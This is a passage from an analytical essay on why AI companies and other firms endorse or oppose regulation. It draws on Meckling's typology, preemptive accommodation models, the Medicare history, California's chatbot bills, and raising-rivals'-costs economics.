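| Negative | Low | Opposition | The company can probably stop the rule |
| Negative | High | Hedging | Some rule is coming, so the company backs a mild one |
| Positive | High | Support | The company wants the rule and has a good chance of getting it |
| Positive | Low | Non-participation | Speaking up would cost goodwill and probably achieve nothing |

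Meckling developed the typology by studying how the European Union created its emissions trading scheme, which requires companies to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. He presented it as probabilistic, so one company that chose a different strategy from the one predicted would not refute it. He also thought hedging was becoming more common.

The difference between opposition and hedging is the most useful part for explaining AI companies, because a company can move from one to the other without any change in what a law would cost it. Suppose a strict law would cost a developer $100 million and a mild one $30 million. If the developer thinks that fighting leaves a 10 per cent chance of the strict law and otherwise no law at all, fighting costs it $10 million on average. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, fighting costs $60 million on average, and the mild law looks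 like a bargain. (This assumes that backing the mild law really does head off the strict one, a question on which game theorists have built formal models.)

A frontier-model rule in 2024 seems to belong in the opposition cell. SB 1047 would have put new duties on OpenAI, no state had yet enacted a law of that kind, and the governor could still veto the bill, as he did. By May 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill that became law as SB 315, California and New York both had frontier-model laws. The audits in SB 315 were a real cost, but some kind of rule now looked likely in any large state that wanted one. That puts both companies in the hedging cell and explains their endorsement, which cost incidence could not. It is less clear what they were hedging against, since a company hedges to avoid something worse and SB 315 was stricter than the laws in California and New York.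 The most likely candidate in Illinois was the liability for harm to children in SB 3261, Anthropic's preferred bill, but that can only have worried OpenAI, since Anthropic had supported it.

Narrow harm laws are hard to place in the typology. The NO FAKES Act falls under "support" for OpenAI if its broad protection for makers of general-purpose tools counts as a benefit. The TAKE IT DOWN Act falls under "hedging" for YouTube, since it added some costs and the Senate had already passed it without dissent. But the same Act had almost no distributional effect on a developer that makes an image generator and runs no platform, and the typology has no category for that case. Companies in that position are free to please the public, which may be why endorsements of narrow laws are so common.

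OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield, doesn't fit Meckling's typology well. The bill would have benefited OpenAI, but experts thought it unlikely to pass. The typology predicts that a company in that position will keep quiet, since speaking up would lose it goodwill and probably gain it nothing. OpenAI backed the bill publicly anyway, and lost goodwill. Perhaps it misjudged the odds, or perhaps the typology, which was designed for public-interest rules that impose costs on companies, doesn't apply to a bill that protects them.

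Perceived pressure is also difficult to measure because it exists in managers' heads. Researchers have to judge it from evidence other than the company's own behaviour, such as vote counts, laws in other states or the governor's public promises. If they inferred from OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill that the company felt pressure, and then used that pressure to explain the endorsement, their argument would be circular.

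### How opponents become supporters

In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) extended the typology to cover change over time, asking why companies that begin by opposing a reform sometimes end up supporting it. They distinguish a company's interest, preferences and position, which people tend to confuse. Its interest is mostly what makes it profitable, whatever the political situation. Its preferences are how it ranks the possible policies in light of that interest. Its position is what it tells the public and the government, given what it thinks it can get. Support is sincere when the policy is the company's first choice, and strategic when the company would prefer something else but doesn't expect to get it.

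Vormedal and Meckling therefore use "sincere" in an unusual sense. They count a company's support for a law as sincere if the company really wants the law, even when its reason is that the law would ruin a competitor. Sincere agreement, as an explanation for AI companies' behaviour, excludes that kind of support, so "interest-based support" is a safer name for their category.

They argue that three kinds of change can lead companies to support regulation. Political change, such as a threat of regulation, an activist campaign or other companies rushing to join the winning side, produces only strategic support, because it leaves companies' interests unchanged. Policy change can alter those interests. Once a law is in force, companies adapt to it, and some discover that they do well under it. A company that has to meet a strict rule in one place may also want its competitors elsewhere to face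 the same rule. German carmakers, for example, lobbied for Europe-wide emission limits in the 1980s after Germany began to require catalytic converters. Market change, such as a new technology, can also alter companies' interests.

Their evidence comes from American climate policy between the mid-1990s and 2020, in electricity, oil and gas, and cars. In the 1990s, companies in all three industries opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. By 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a bill for a national system of tradable emission permits, they had split. The power company Duke Energy supported such a system even though it generated nearly 70 per cent of its electricity from coal. Its chief executive, Jim Rogers, had explained in 2005 that when a parade forms in Washington, "you can jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours".

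Exelon supported the permits too, but it generated over 90 per cent of its power from nuclear plants and stood to gain the equivalent of 36 per cent of its operating income. As one would expect, coal-heavy supporters insisted on free permits, and many stayed in trade associations that were working against the bill, while Exelon left the US Chamber of Commerce in protest at its opposition to climate regulation.

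Companies that support a policy because of pressure should withdraw their support when the pressure ends, and some did. American Electric Power had backed the permit system but a few years later opposed the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, when it still got about 70 per cent of its power from coal. General Motors sided with the Trump administration in the legal fight over looser fuel-economy standards, then changed sides shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election. Dominion, by contrast, cut coal from 47.5 to 15 per cent of its generation between 2006 and 2017, and defended the Clean Power Plan even when the government was trying to repeal it.

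This theory is better than a fixed typology, but the method has a weakness. Vormedal and Meckling infer a company's interest from its assets and call its position sincere if it matches that interest. They would therefore classify a manager's support for a costly law as strategic even if it came from conviction. Vormedal and Meckling also check whether a company takes the same position in different settings, which helps, but most of their judgements rest on the assets.

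Researchers have classified the fuel-economy case in different ways. In 2011, American carmakers publicly supported a target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. Kim and Darnall treat Ford's support as a model of proactive behaviour, because the company had invested in an efficient engine and wanted one national standard. Vormedal and Meckling classify the carmakers' support as strategic. The industry had failed to weaken the previous target, General Motors and Chrysler had needed a government rescue, and California was threatening to impose stricter rules, with 13 other states ready to follow. Both accounts have the facts about right. Ford may have been readier than its rivals, but the timing makes more sense if the industry was under pressure, because Ford's engine alone doesn't explain why all three big American carmakers supported the target together.

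Policy change may already be affecting which laws AI developers support. Large developers already have to meet California's disclosure duties, which gives them some reason to want the same duties everywhere. If so, a developer that endorses SB 315 could support the disclosure duties because they suit its interests, and the audits only because it saw no way to avoid them.

### Companies that agree in private

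In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos found that some companies pretended to dislike a law they liked, the reverse of the problem discussed so far. He studied federal limits on methane leaks from oil and gas sites, which the Obama administration introduced, the Trump administration rescinded and the Biden administration reinstated. The rule was much the same each time, so changes in companies' positions had to come from something else. Drahos conducted 71 confidential interviews between 2022 and 2024, 28 of them with people from oil and gas companies and their trade associations, and read internal documents that a congressional inquiry had released.

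Under Obama, the industry was united in opposing the rule publicly, but some companies privately favoured it. A few had told regulators or their own trade associations so, but none said so in public. Drahos calls this strategic opposition, and his interviewees gave reasons for it. A company that breaks with its trade association loses influence there that it will want on other issues, and the association becomes less effective if its members keep quarrelling in public. "We had our opinion, but we also wanted to be a team player too," one executive recalled. Others worried that supporting a modest rule would bring on a harsher one, a danger Drahos calls precipitation risk.

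The industry's united opposition to federal methane regulation ended under Trump, when twelve companies, starting with ExxonMobil, came out in support of it. If the threat of regulation were the only pressure that mattered, we would expect the opposite, because the government was trying to get rid of the rule. But finding and fixing leaks had become cheaper, and investors' attitudes had changed. In late 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets had written to companies about methane. By August 2019, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion were asking them to support federal regulation.

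Large companies also thought that leaks at badly run sites were damaging the reputation of all natural gas, including their own. In Drahos's account, some of them therefore genuinely wanted regulation, even though it cost them money. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic worries about a careless rival discrediting the whole AI industry.

When Biden took office, the Democrats controlled Congress and could restore the rule by a simple majority. Drahos calls this policy inevitability, meaning that once companies believe a rule is coming whatever they do, they gain more from a say in its details than from resisting it. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, announced its support in 2021, and its internal documents show it wanted "a seat at the table".

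The methane case is a limited guide to AI companies' behavior. Cutting methane leaks is unusually cheap because companies can sell the gas they save, and Drahos notes that companies supported some form of regulation, leaving open how strict it should be. Interviewees from companies that backed the rule also had good reason to mention reputation and leave out any advantage over smaller competitors, which other executives accused them of seeking.

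Still, strategic opposition is worth looking for in AI, where trade associations do much of the opposing. When TechNet lobbied against AB 3211, a silent member may have agreed with the association or may have privately liked the bill. Microsoft and Adobe eventually broke with their own association, BSA, although the bill's text had changed by then. Precipitation risk also seems real, since Illinois adopted most of SB 53's duties and added an audit requirement.

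### What timing can show

In a single blog post, YouTube backed the NO FAKES Act, which it had helped to shape, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the Senate had already passed. Its support for the first was proactive and its support for the second was reactive. The labels therefore describe what a company does about a particular bill. Calling YouTube proactive wouldn't help us predict what it will do next unless we added a claim about what the next bill would cost it or how likely that bill is to pass.

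With such a claim added, the distinction does predict when a company will endorse a law. A company that dislikes a law but expects it to pass should endorse it late, after some public sign that it is coming, such as a lopsided vote or a similar law in another state. It should ask for the mildest version available and lose interest if the threat fades. A company that expects to gain from the law has reason to speak up early, while its support can still affect the outcome, and to keep supporting the law when others give up. If a company changed its mind because of the cost, its endorsement should follow an amendment or a fall in the cost of complying, regardless of the vote count.

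Early support for a law is better evidence of a company's willingness than late support. A late endorsement may come from a reluctant company or, as Drahos's executives show, from a willing one that was waiting for its peers.

AB 3211 shows how hard it is to apply the test. OpenAI's support became public just after the final amendments and long after the Assembly's unanimous vote, which suggests that the new text mattered more to the company than the vote did. But a bill that survives to the last week of a session is also more likely to become law than it was earlier in the year. Cost and pressure changed together, so the dates can't fully separate their effects.

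General Motors is a clearer case because only the politics had changed in the few weeks after the 2020 election, and its cars had not become noticeably more efficient. The equivalent evidence for OpenAI's 2026 change of position on frontier-model rules would be a period when such rules became more likely to pass but no cheaper to follow.

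## Preemptive accommodation

Preemptive accommodation is an attempt to change the odds that a law will pass, whereas a company that endorses a law because it expects the law to pass is only responding to those odds. Meckling's hedging companies use this tactic when they back a mild rule to head off a strict one. Economists have worked out when it should succeed, although they first studied companies that restrain themselves rather than companies that endorse laws.

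### How restraint can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that pollute and consumers who would like them to pollute less. The two sides move in order:

1. The companies decide how much to cut their pollution voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise for a law. Organising is expensive, because someone has to find members, raise money and learn how the legislature works.
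3. If consumers organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. If they don't, the voluntary cuts are all they get.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a law would cut emissions by 50 tonnes, each tonne cut is worth $1 million to consumers, and organising would cost them $20 million. If the companies do nothing, consumers will organise, because they would gain $50 million from the law, or $30 million after the cost of organising. Now suppose the companies cut 31 tonnes before anyone has organised. The law would then cut only 19 more tonnes, and consumers would have to spend $20 million to gain $19 million, so they don't organise.

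Both sides are better off in this example. Consumers gain $31 million in cleaner air instead of a net $30 million, and the companies cut 31 tonnes instead of 50. Economists had long studied how companies keep competitors out of a market, usually by making entry less profitable. Here the companies keep consumers out of politics by giving them cleaner air.

The model predicts that companies will restrain themselves more where people can organise more cheaply. If organising were free, consumers would organise even to get the last tonne cut, so the companies would have to cut 50 tonnes to prevent it. If organising cost $60 million, consumers would never do it, and the companies could carry on polluting.

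To test this, Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more when the threat was greater. This supports the theory's claim that companies restrain themselves under threat, but not its claim that their restraint prevents laws. Membership is also an imperfect measure, because places with many conservationists probably have more angry customers and more lawsuits too, which might lead companies to clean up.

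Critics may also recognize when companies are restraining themselves to preempt a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a later model in which activists can boycott a company. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the company, because activists keep up a boycott to make it regulate itself. With a regulator, the same possibility helps the company, which restrains itself to preempt a public rule. The activists, who know that a concession could prevent the law they want, then boycott to make that law more likely.

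### When the concession is a law

A factory that cuts its emissions benefits the public directly, whereas an AI company that endorses a bill only makes legislators somewhat more likely to pass it. If the bill was going to pass anyway, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act probably was when YouTube endorsed it, the endorsement gives the public no additional benefit. In the model, people should then want a stricter rule as much as they did before.

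Unlike a promise, an enacted law binds companies that would never have volunteered, and a company can't quietly drop it when attention moves on. It may therefore satisfy critics who would dismiss a voluntary code.

But a law can also help people who want a stricter one, as SB 53 did in Illinois. Other states can copy its definitions, and it may give an agency a reason to ask for more powers. A company that concedes a mild law in one state may therefore make it easier to write a harsher one in another.

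An AI company may also move later than the companies in Maxwell and colleagues' model, which act before anyone has organised. It may endorse a mild bill after campaigners have organised behind a strict one. By then the campaigners have spent much of the money and effort that organising takes, so they would save little by giving up. The company's best hope is that legislators or the governor will decide that the mild bill is enough.

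A company can gain from endorsing a mild law even if the endorsement only slightly reduces the chance of a strict one. Suppose a strict rule would cost the company $400 million and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, for an expected cost of $120 million. Endorsing a mild law would cost it $10 million. If *p* is the chance of the strict rule after the endorsement, the company's expected cost in millions of dollars becomes 10 + 400*p*. That is less than 120 whenever *p* is below 27.5 per cent, a reduction of more than 2.5 percentage points.

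| Chance of the strict rule after the endorsement | Expected cost | Compared with not endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $90 million | Saves $30 million |
| 27.5% | $120 million | Breaks even |
| 30% | $130 million | Loses $10 million |
| 35% | $150 million | Loses $30 million |

Endorsing therefore pays if it cuts the chance of the strict rule by more than 2.5 percentage points, which is the cost of endorsing divided by the cost of the strict rule (10/400). The required cut would be the same if the strict rule had started with an 80 per cent chance. The last row of the table shows the case where the mild law becomes a precedent. Endorsing then costs the company $10 million and raises the chance of the strict rule to 35 per cent, because legislators get used to regulating the industry.

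The $10 million figure applies only if the mild law needs the company's support to pass. If the law will pass anyway, endorsing it costs the company almost nothing, so even a tiny effect on the strict rule would make the endorsement worthwhile.

Nobody can measure a change of 2.5 percentage points in a bill's chances. An experienced lobbyist might tell a 30 per cent chance from a 60 per cent chance, but surely not from a 27 per cent one, so companies have to guess. This is also a problem for anyone studying them, because almost any endorsement that burdens a company little could be preemptive accommodation if there was any prospect of a stricter bill.

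### Do concessions reduce demand for regulation?

Whether the tactic can work depends partly on how people respond to it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The bird-conservation society Audubon helped with the study of activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which would be hard to arrange among AI developers.

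Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020) similarly concluded that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate what companies do in other countries.

Later evidence is less encouraging for companies. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two preregistered experiments with over 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the US population. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, and is the usual label for companies' voluntary efforts in those areas.) Preregistration means researchers commit to their analysis before they see the data, which makes it harder to keep trying different analyses until one gives the result they want.

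The first experiment was about Coca-Cola and bills that would require a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. Only some participants learned about the company's pledges on plastic waste. Some also read that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bottle bill, some read that it opposed the bill, and the rest read nothing about its position. Neither version required deception, because Coca-Cola has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for regulation. They made the company look more moral and more credible, but did not make it meaningfully better at persuading people for or against the bill.

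In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinion as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to address the problem, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth endorsed. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the experimenters compared separate groups, and by about 5 points when they compared each person's own answers.

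Two opposite effects seem to explain the small change. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought so tended to support regulation more. But the readers were also more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for regulation. An AI company that endorses a deepfake law could easily have the same mixed effect. It might reassure people about deepfakes while also showing them that AI companies can accept regulation.

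Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which the whole industry takes part, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, and the drop was only marginally significant. An effect this small would be a risky basis for a political strategy.

Still, the replication covered only the general public. Kim and colleagues point out that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make a company more credible when it lobbies regulators directly, or change what activists campaign for. The replication therefore doesn't contradict Malhotra and colleagues' findings on activists and officials, and those groups probably matter more than the general public for AI bills, which few voters follow. None of these experiments tested the effect of passing a mild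 law.

### Did employers want the welfare state?

The best evidence on concessions that took the form of laws is historical. American business groups often announced support for a new social programme shortly before it passed. The political scientist Peter Swenson thinks changes in what employers wanted largely explain the growth of the welfare state. In his account, large companies that already paid for pensions and other benefits wanted the government to take over the cost, because they competed with smaller companies that provided none. He argues that the Depression led to the Social Security Act of 1935 mainly because it changed these large employers' economic interests.

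Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, objected that a group's position often shows only what it thinks it can get. They call the difficulty of distinguishing this from what the group wants "the problem of preferences". For example, an employer might want no state pension at all but find that Congress is choosing between a small pension and a large one. If the employer backs the small one and it passes, anyone who studies only the last vote will conclude that the employer won, although it lost earlier, when having no pension stopped being an option.

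Hacker and Pierson support this with the history before 1935. When the states made most social policy, employers could threaten to move elsewhere, and no state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929. The Depression then weakened business and gave the Democrats enormous majorities in Congress. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who advised the government on the Social Security Act, estimated that only about 5 per cent of employers favoured anything like it. Hacker and Pierson argue that many of these employers backed the Act because they feared something worse.

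Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, applied the idea to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. By 1960 its opponents could see that liberals were gaining power in Congress and would eventually pass some version of it. Business groups and the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, therefore helped to pass Kerr-Mills, a modest programme under which states gave medical aid to poor elderly people. They hoped this would head off the demand for Medicare. It didn't, and unions kept building support for the larger plan.

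The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) opposed Medicare in any form until the 1964 election, which the Democrats won by a landslide. In late November it met with leaders of several large companies, and it then urged its members to back a milder plan from John Byrnes, a Republican congressman, which would let older people choose whether to buy government insurance. In February 1965 M. E. Feary, who supervised employee benefits at the NAM, wrote to Byrnes listing five features of his plan that industry could strongly support.

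Swenson read Feary's letter as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman noticed that all five of its points compared Byrnes's plan with the Johnson administration's plan, not with having no programme. In the same month, the NAM was telling its members to write to Congress against Medicare. Broockman compares the letter to a patient's request for a less painful root canal, which doesn't mean that the patient wants a root canal.

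The concession backfired when Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee responsible for the bill, unexpectedly combined the administration's hospital insurance with the two plans that opponents had designed to replace it, Byrnes's and the medical association's. Byrnes's plan became Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, and the medical association's became Medicaid, which covers the poor.

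Mills may also have been practising preemptive accommodation, on a larger scale. In Broockman's view, he expanded Medicare to forestall demands for universal national health insurance, and he succeeded. Kerr-Mills had provided medical care in only a few states, so it left most of the demand for Medicare intact. The 1965 law gave older people, the most sympathetic group without insurance, much of what they needed. The contrast fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which a concession works only if it is large enough to make further organising seem pointless.

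Swenson replied in *Misrepresented Interests* that scholars have relied too much on the official positions of national business organisations, which are poor evidence of what businesses actually thought, and have wrongly discounted evidence that businesses supported moderate reforms. The historian Chapin (2019) agrees, and says that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. Drahos's interviews with oil executives make this plausible. But Broockman cites a January 1965 poll in which the NAM's members were almost unanimously against Medicare.

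The two sides disagree about what would show that support was strategic. Hacker and Pierson rely mainly on what employers wanted before they lost power, and on an account of why only certain options were available. Broockman looks at how a group's stated position changes over time and between audiences. He counts support as strategic if the position shifts when the politics shifts but the programme costs the group as much as ever. Swenson gives more weight to what businesses said in private, where they had less reason to pretend. On his view, showing that a trade association was bluffing isn't enough, because its members may have disagreed with it all along.

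Broockman's argument about the NAM is more convincing. The NAM changed its position within weeks of the election, and Medicare had not become any cheaper for manufacturers by then. Feary's letter also shows that private documents can mislead, because people writing to an ally leave out what both already know. Swenson's warning still applies to AI, where much of the public record consists of letters from trade associations.

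### California's chatbot bills

In September 2025 California legislators passed two bills on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company and conversation. Reports and lawsuits had alleged that chatbots helped young users kill themselves or engaged them in sexual role play. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companions to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. SB 243, a milder bill by Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to tell users they were talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide, and to take reasonable measures against sexual content for minors.

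Several industry groups at first opposed both SB 243 and AB 1064, then backed SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, according to *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025). By then they had won large concessions in SB 243, with amendments that removed third-party audits, delayed some requirements and exempted products such as video games and smart speakers. As the bill got weaker, its original supporters left. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, withdrew its support days before the final vote, as did the Tech Oversight Project and the state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics.

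| Group | SB 243, as amended | AB 1064 | Spending on California lobbying, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress (funders include Google, Apple and Amazon) | Called it "practical, targeted, and workable" | Opposed | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA, a technology trade association | Called it more reasonable than AB 1064 | Opposed | $60,000 |
| TechNet | Still had concerns | Opposed | Nearly $200,000 |
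| American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | Withdrew its support | Supported | Over $94,000 |

These sums cover all the bills each group lobbied on, so they overstate what it spent lobbying on chatbot bills. They also leave out the summer, when the lobbying was probably heaviest, and they don't include advertising. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 in three months on online ads about California politics, and more than two dozen of those ads attacked AB 1064. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads against the bill.

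Some of this looks very much like preemptive accommodation. CCIA praised SB 243 by comparing it with AB 1064, just as Feary had compared Byrnes's plan with the administration's. But SB 243 had also become much cheaper to comply with, so cost incidence predicts the same change of position. The early opposition, which was followed by concessions, may also not have been entirely sincere. Broockman notes that groups sometimes exaggerate their dislike of a bill they could accept, hoping for further concessions.

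It is unclear whether these groups would still have backed SB 243 if AB 1064 had died in committee. TechNet and the American Innovators Network didn't back SB 243 even when AB 1064 was on its way to the governor. The American Innovators Network told Newsom that SB 243 would invite speculative lawsuits that small companies would find hard to absorb. Even the milder bill may have been too expensive for those companies to accept as a way to avoid AB 1064, or they may have left others to make the concession.

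The bills did not conflict, so Newsom could have signed both. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills and would have welcomed that. SB 243 could therefore protect the industry from AB 1064 only if Newsom treated it as a substitute. Lima-Strong reports that Newsom's office had been consulted on the late amendments, so the industry had some reason to hope he would.

In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he thought so broad that it might keep minors from using chatbots altogether. The Chamber of Progress and CCIA had wanted this result. Newsom might have vetoed AB 1064 anyway, as he had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, so the result doesn't prove that their accommodation worked. But signing a milder bill on the same subject must have made the veto easier to defend, and the illustrative calculation requires only a small effect.

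The relief ended in 2026, when Padilla and Bauer-Kahan joined Buffy Wicks in authoring SB 1119, the child-safety bill that OpenAI supported. The paediatricians had feared the opposite, that a weak SB 243 would set a harmful precedent for other states, which might copy it and consider the matter closed. A mild law can lead to stricter ones or become a template for equally weak ones, and a company deciding whether to endorse it has to guess which is more likely.

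### From one harm to another

SB 243 and AB 1064 dealt with the same harm, so one could plausibly stand in for the other. It is less obvious how a law against sexual deepfakes could relieve the pressure for frontier-model rules. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, people stop organising because companies have already dealt with much of the problem. If a company cleans up its smoke but still pours waste into a river, people who care about the river have as much reason to organise as before. Likewise, removing deepfakes within 48 hours does nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

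Public opinion might still connect them. In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support stopping AI development and use altogether. In the group that read nothing about deception, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats already supported a ban. If alarm about one harm makes people want to restrict AI in general, dealing with that harm might reassure them. But the experiments show only that alarm about one use of AI can spread to AI in general. Reassurance may not spread in the same way, and a well-publicised law against deepfakes also reminds people that deepfakes exist.

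*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people on average preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, whatever AI was being used for, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. A narrow law might therefore reduce the demand for frontier rules if it made AI as a whole seem less risky, but a law about one kind of image seems unlikely to do that.

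Politicians are a more promising audience because they need to show that they have acted on AI, and voters may not ask exactly what they did. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, his office pointed out that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, including bills against deepfakes. We can't know whether he would have signed SB 1047 without those bills, but he could point to them if anyone accused him of doing nothing.

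A narrow law could also split a coalition. Mills's expansion of Medicare weakened the campaign for universal insurance by taking older people out of it. In Illinois, SB 3261 combined safety plans for frontier models with protections for children. If legislators had already passed a separate law for children, some of them might have had less reason to vote for the rest. This works only if the narrow law satisfies people whose votes or sympathy the broader rule needs. The record labels and actors behind the NO FAKES Act don't fit that description well, because they were not the groups pushing for frontier rules.

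So far the narrow laws have not prevented frontier regulation. California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier rules after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. The narrow laws may have delayed these rules or made them milder, but a company that endorsed deepfake laws to avoid frontier regulation did not avoid it in those states.

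## Raising rivals' costs through compliance

Preemptive accommodation treats the cost of a law as the price of avoiding something worse. But a costly law can also be profitable in itself, if it costs a company's competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens. They were economists writing about antitrust law, and they compared the tactic with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its rivals close and then raises its prices. Their argument goes like this:

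1. A large company sets the price in a market that it shares with many small competitors.
2. Each small competitor expands until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
3. If something raises the cost of that extra unit, the small competitors make less at any given price.
4. Some of their customers turn to the large company, which can then charge more, sell more, or both.
5. The large company's own costs may rise too. It still gains if, at its old level of sales, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

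Raising rivals' costs works even if no rival goes out of business. It also brings in profits at once, whereas predatory pricing means losing money now for profits that may never arrive. A company can raise its rivals' costs through exclusive deals with distributors, an advertising race, or the government. Salop and Scheffman point out that a mandatory product standard may shut out competitors while costing the large company almost nothing.

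The size of the gain depends on the large company's market share (σ), on how sharply customers cut back when the price rises (ε), and on how readily the small competitors expand when it rises (*s*). If a rule adds an amount Δ to the small competitors' cost of an extra unit, the large company can raise its price without losing sales by about

Δ / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)*s*)).

Suppose a company has half the market, and a 1 per cent rise in price makes customers buy 1 per cent less and small competitors supply 2 per cent more. A rule that adds $1 to the competitors' unit cost then lets the large company charge 50 cents more. It gains if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost. If it had 90 per cent of the market, it could charge only about 17 cents more. Tiny competitors do little to hold the price down, so the large company gains little from raising their costs.

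The small competitors don't always lose, because the higher price may make up for their higher costs. Customers usually lose, but Salop and Scheffman allow an exception where the tactic also increases demand for the product. A safety audit that businesses trusted might do that for AI.

### Workplace safety and pollution rules

Bartel and Thomas looked for this effect in American manufacturing in *Predation through Regulation* (1985; final journal version 1987). They distinguished a rule's direct effect, which is what a company spends to comply, from its indirect effect, which is the advantage a company gains when the rule burdens its competitors more. The burden can be unequal because compliance is more expensive for some companies, or because inspectors enforce the rule more strictly against them.

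They expected large companies to gain because a big plant can spread the cost of compliance over more output. Unionised companies would gain because they already tended to have higher safety standards, so the rules would mainly force non-union competitors to catch up. Companies in the North and Midwest had older plants that were expensive to upgrade, but pollution rules were stricter for new plants and for areas with clean air, which hurt companies in the South and West.

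Regulation could also favor small companies. The Cato Institute's *How large small plants fare under environmental regulation* notes that inspectors may visit small plants less often and less carefully. But Bartel and Thomas found more workplace safety inspections per worker at small plants, a difference that had largely disappeared by 1978.

Their data covered manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They measured the burden of safety rules by fines from the federal workplace safety agency, and the burden of pollution rules by each industry's spending on pollution control. They tested whether the effect of regulation on wages and profits varied with an industry's average plant size, the share of its workers who were unionised and the share who worked in the North and Midwest.

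Regulation was associated with lower profits when the analysis ignored differences between industries in unionisation and location. When it allowed for them, heavily unionised and northern industries gained from regulation. Through the effect of regulation, going from the lowest to the highest union share raised the return on assets by 12.8 per cent, and the equivalent figure for northern location was 8.7 per cent.

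Plant size, the factor that matters most for AI, had a weak effect on profits. The advantage of larger plants faded above about 200 workers. For industries with average union and northern shares, the estimated effect on profits was negative at every plant size that Bartel and Thomas report. Workers' pay did rise with plant size, so workers may have captured much of the gain. Bartel and Thomas also distrusted their profit data.

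The study compares industries, so it can't show whether one company took sales from another. It also doesn't show that anyone lobbied for the rules. Calling the rules "predation" is too strong, because Bartel and Thomas acknowledge that they did not test whether the benefits to workers and the public outweighed the costs. The result for unionised companies is probably the most useful for AI, since it suggests that a company can gain from a law that makes its competitors do what it already does.

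### How large an advantage does a company need?

Xcel Energy, the largest utility in Colorado, opposed a 2004 ballot measure that required utilities to use more renewable energy. The measure passed, and Xcel found that it hurt competitors with older gas plants far more than it hurt Xcel. By 2007 the company was campaigning for a stricter version. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) uses this case to introduce a model of when companies lobby for laws that raise their own costs.

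Two companies sell the same product. Each offers a policymaker campaign contributions, the policymaker decides how strict a rule to adopt, and the companies then compete. The price is α minus the total amount they sell. A rule of stringency *r* adds *r* times *c* to the cost of each unit, and *c* can differ between the companies. If company *i* sells *q*ᵢ and its rival *j* sells *q*ⱼ, company *i* earns

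*q*ᵢ(α − *q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ − *rc*ᵢ).

It earns most by selling (α − *q*ⱼ − *rc*ᵢ)/2. The rival's best choice has the same form, and solving the two equations together gives

*q*ᵢ = (α + *r*(*c*ⱼ − 2*c*ᵢ))/3.

The company's margin on each unit then also equals *q*ᵢ, so its profit is the square of that amount:

(α + *r*(*c*ⱼ − 2*c*ᵢ))²/9.

A stricter rule increases this profit only if *c*ᵢ is less than half of *c*ⱼ, because a rise in a company's own unit cost hurts it twice as much as an equal rise in its rival's helps it. When either company's unit cost rises by $1, the price rises by only about 33 cents, so that company earns about 67 cents less on each unit and its rival earns about 33 cents more.

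The table applies this formula to invented numbers, with α = 12 and *r* = 2.

| Case | *c* for A and B | A's profit | B's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | 16 | 16 | 4.00 |
| A is much better prepared | 0.2 and 1 | 19.36 | 7.84 | 4.80 |
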